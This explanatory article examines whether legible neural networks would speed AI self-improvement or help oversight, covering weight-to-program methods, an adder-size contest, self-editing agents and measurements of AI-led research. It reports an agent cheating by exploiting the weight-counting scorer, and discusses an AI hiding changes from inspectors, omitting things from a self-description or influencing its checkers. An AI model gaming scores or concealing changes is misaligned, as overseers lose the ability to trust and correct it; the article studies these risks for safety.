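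Other methods turn weights into programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer during training so that software could convert the result into readable Python. Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and automatically recovered working Python for 32 of them. In 2026, Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write programs that stand in for attention heads. If such methods worked on a whole language model, an AI could extract its program, improve it and compile it back into weights. So far they work only on simple tasks or individual parts of a model.

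Language models that write weights already seem to design them as programs. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), they wrote networks to play unpublished games, working from a description of the rules. The networks closely matched the Python programs that the same models wrote, and on new levels they did better than networks of the same shape trained on examples. The researchers also rebuilt 21 transformers from earlier work on AI-written weights. In these, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. An AI that writes a network from scratch may therefore produce a sparse, orderly one without any special training method, as long as it knows what the network should compute.

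### The smallest adder

The AdderBoard, a contest that the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs, shows how written and trained weights differ on one task. Entrants build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy:

| Model | Weights | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| First entry by Anthropic's Claude Code | 6,080 | Trained |
| First entry by OpenAI's Codex | 1,644 | Trained |
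| MicroAdder, March 2026 | 57 | Trained |
| Smallest hand-set entry, April 2026 | 10 | Set by hand |
| Infinity Machine, October 2026 | 5 | Designed by an AI agent |

The counts leave out fixed position codes and include shared weights only once, so part of each solution is in the architecture.

AI agents contributed to both trained and hand-set entries. On the April leaderboard, 12 of the 19 trained entries credit an AI tool, including the seven smallest. Seven of the 21 hand-set entries do, but none of the six smallest, although a missing credit doesn't prove that nobody used AI. The agent described in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) found the five-weight adder in a single eight-minute run that cost $1.05. In a later session, the agent cheated by exploiting the program that counts the weights, so anyone who lets an AI rewrite networks for a score also needs to protect the scoring.

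*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes how Zarechnev and Claude shrank a trained adder from 242 weights to 57. They repeatedly checked the trained weights for waste. For instance, two numbers that shaped the representation of digits had become almost equal, so they merged the two. A row of one matrix was close to zero, so they deleted it. They retrained the network after each change, and both of these changes worked.

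But reading the weights didn't always reveal what would work. Two of the matrices looked so different that sharing one set of weights between them seemed hopeless, yet the network still added perfectly after retraining, using a different solution. Several changes that ruined a network with 170 weights were harmless in one with 74. Zarechnev concluded that every assumption needs testing again at each new size. So even with fewer than 200 weights to read, an AI that redesigns a network and lets training set the weights can't rely on what it learned from the previous version.

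### Labels and interactions

No person could read all the parts of a larger legible network, so an AI would have to label them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write about 100 candidate programs to describe each weight they studied. Their sparse models have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so labelling every weight in one model would take several million candidates. Assuming each candidate costs a tenth of a cent, a label would cost 10 cents, and labelling a network with 10 million nonzero weights would cost $1 million. That excludes the compute for testing, which takes two runs of the model over the test text per candidate. A large AI company could afford this for a network it cared about.

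More computation doesn't guarantee better labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents test and revise their descriptions of features inside language models. For each description, an agent wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't. Revised descriptions beat the first attempt for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds of revision. When the first attempt remained the best, the feature usually had several meanings or no clear one.

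Interactions between parts probably limit rewriting more than the work of labeling them does. A network with 10,000 parts needs 10,000 labels, but it has about 50 million pairs of parts that might affect each other. Sparse connections help a great deal, because if each part connects directly to only ten others, there are 50,000 direct connections to check.

Parts can also affect each other without a direct connection. Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so raising one token's share lowers the others'. Normalisation rescales the residual stream, so a large new contribution shrinks everything already there. If two parts back each other up, an AI that tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that it can delete both.

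## Does an AI need a legible network to improve itself?

An AI doesn't need a legible network to improve itself. AI systems already write their own training data, rewrite the software around them and do a growing share of the research behind their successors, without reading their weights. Legibility could still give an AI another way to improve itself, or help people see what it has changed. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, and some doubt that either matters much.

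### Writing its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write notes for itself to learn from. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on its implications. For each set, the software trains a copy of the model on the notes, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The original model then learns to write notes more like the set that helped most.

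The researchers tested this on a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly:

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
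| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model never receives its weights as input, and the researchers call putting them in its prompt infeasible. At one token per weight, the prompt would be 7 billion tokens long. Gradient descent changes the weights, so the model only has to learn which notes work well as training data.

This approach is slow because the software has to train and question a copy of the model to test each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL lets the model choose only its training data and settings, although a self-edit could in principle be any code.

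### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

An AI agent is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and organises its work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite this code while the model stayed fixed. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. That program changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they used tests instead. Even if every line of a new testing tool's code is readable, the tool might help an agent built on one model and hinder an agent built on another.

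The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, and when each round had to build on the latest version.

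The seed AI argument fits this part of the system well, because the agent rewrites Python that both it and people can read. But its ability to program comes from weights it doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues leave training a new model to future work, and their agent can't change the rules for choosing which version to build on. Later systems, including Hyperagents, let an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

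### Doing the research

AI companies also use agents to write training code and run experiments. CORE-Bench, one test of this kind of work, requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. The company estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

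*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. Claude's ratings of its own work could be biased, and the share of work it leads doesn't show how much faster that work goes.

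METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed-up. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that, on a combined measure of many benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

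METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much, if at all, tools for reading networks contributed.

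A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. They in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally:

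rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, tripling this rate takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra's own estimate is 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 times now, because the easiest improvements are made first. These estimates are very uncertain, but they imply a large gain from a route that doesn't depend on legible weights.

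### The argument that legibility is dangerous

Some people fear that legibility would give an AI a faster way to improve itself. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a LessWrong post from 2023, describes a hypothetical AI that figures out how its own network works and rewrites the network's methods as ordinary algorithms. It could then improve those algorithms directly, without expensive training runs. It could also rewrite only some parts and leave the rest as neural networks. The post recommends that developers never let an advanced AI examine its own weights.

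The post also argues that an AI that could edit itself precisely might keep its goals, whereas a successor it trained might have different ones. But when a commenter suggested that people could use the same readability to detect bad goals, the post's author replied that goals probably aren't written down explicitly anywhere in the network. If so, an AI would also struggle to confirm that an edit had preserved its goals.

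The author is least sure of the assumption that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently, because graphics processors are already very good at multiplying matrices. Weight-sparse transformers run poorly on those chips, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. An AI could still learn a better method from a slow, readable network and then train a fast network to use it.

Legibility could also speed up AI development by helping human researchers. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan conclude that whether to publish a finding depends mainly on how much it would help make AI safe compared with how much it would help make AI more capable. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* is more pessimistic and predicts that most such research will make AI more capable instead of easier to oversee.

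H3, a language-model design that drew on interpretability research, was one case that prompted the discussion. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that other researchers had also credited interpretability for advances, but that as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached the best models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, credits close study of attention, including tokens that attract a surprising amount of it, with "numerous fundamental improvements". That work involved ordinary networks, so researchers can get useful ideas from studying a network that nobody designed to be legible.

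### The argument that legibility is protective

If an AI does rewrite itself, people may be safer when they can read the result. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with mathematical proofs that they meet requirements set by people. Interpretability tools would help turn what a network has learned into a program, and other AI tools would help prove that the program meets the requirements. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a simple program can check each step, so people could verify the AI's work without being as capable as it is.

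Tegmark and Omohundro also say that an AI nobody can read could be required to prove that its recommended actions are safe, so their approach doesn't always need a legible network. It does need a precise definition of "safe", and a proof about a program's effects on the world holds only as far as the proof's description of the world is accurate. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic advanced AI would keep to its original goals.

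More modest checks could still help. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes tools that would let experts in fields such as medicine or law question a model and order specific corrections without knowing how networks work. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that reading a model's internals can add useful evidence to other safeguards, even if it can't be made highly reliable.

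Limited human attention also weakens this protection. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a person, according to IT之家's report. Although people can read transcripts without special tools, they see only about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Legible weights would need automated checkers too, and someone would have to make sure that the AI under inspection couldn't influence the checkers.

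### The argument that training is faster

The argument that legibility matters little starts from the record of the past decade. Chan's comment cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that make use of more compute eventually beat designs that build in human ideas about structure. Chan thinks it applies to almost all attempts to add structure to neural networks. Attention, residual connections and layer normalisation came up as exceptions in the same discussion. These helped networks train better but did not make their weights easy to read.

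Training also changes billions of weights at once and needs only a measure of success. It has produced broad gains so far, while AI agents that edit language models directly have mostly removed specific faults or added narrow skills.

This argument is weakest where training is expensive or success is hard to measure. If an AI could see from the weights that an idea would fail, it could skip the experiment. In Cotra's formula, experiments account for half of progress, so an AI with plenty of labour but too little compute would gain from any reliable way to run fewer of them.

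### How the performance penalty changes the arguments

The same formula gives a rough test of whether legible networks would speed up progress. If each experiment needs *m* times as much compute because the network is legible, a fixed budget buys 1/*m* as many experiments, and the rate of progress falls by a factor of √*m*. To make up for this, legibility would have to make the researchers' labour *m* times as productive.

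With weight-sparse transformers, *m* is at least 100, so without a gain in productivity, progress would slow to a tenth of its former rate or less. A design that needs 5% more compute would speed up progress if it made labour just over 5% more productive. But the designs that need so little extra compute mostly show where a network stores what it knows about a subject, which would do little to help an AI invent a better way to think.

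A weight-sparse system could interpret its own network more easily than a dense one trained on the same budget, but it would be much less capable and so would be worse at choosing what to change. The dense system would probably improve faster through ordinary training.

A strong dense AI could avoid accepting this penalty for its whole network by training a small legible model on one kind of behaviour, studying how that model works and using what it learns in its next training run. The danger argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone building a legible frontier model. Keeping legible designs secret would also give little protection once AI systems could invent their own.

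People could use a strong opaque AI in the same way, by having it produce a readable version of itself for inspection. If the readable version only describes the original, people have to trust that it includes everything important, and the AI that wrote it may have reasons to leave things out. If it replaces the original, people can check the system they are running, but they have to accept any loss in performance. Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs would remove the need to trust the AI that wrote the program, but only if people run that program.

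### What would favour each position

Different observations would support each of the three positions:

| Observation | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| An AI makes broad improvements to a readable network without training it, and does much worse on an equally capable dense one | Legibility is dangerous |
| An AI discovers a better design by reading circuits, and the design still helps in the largest models | Legibility is dangerous |
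| Inspectors find harmful changes in readable networks that they miss in dense ones, and can keep up with the AI making the changes | Legibility is protective |
| Research keeps accelerating, and AI researchers work about as fast without tools for reading weights | Legibility matters little |

A company could test the last row by giving interpretability tools to some of its research agents and not others. To test harmful changes, an AI could hide a change in a sparse network and in a dense network with the same loss, and inspectors who don't know what the change is could look for it in both. The AI should be free to choose where to hide the change, because an AI that knows which parts people can read may hide it elsewhere.
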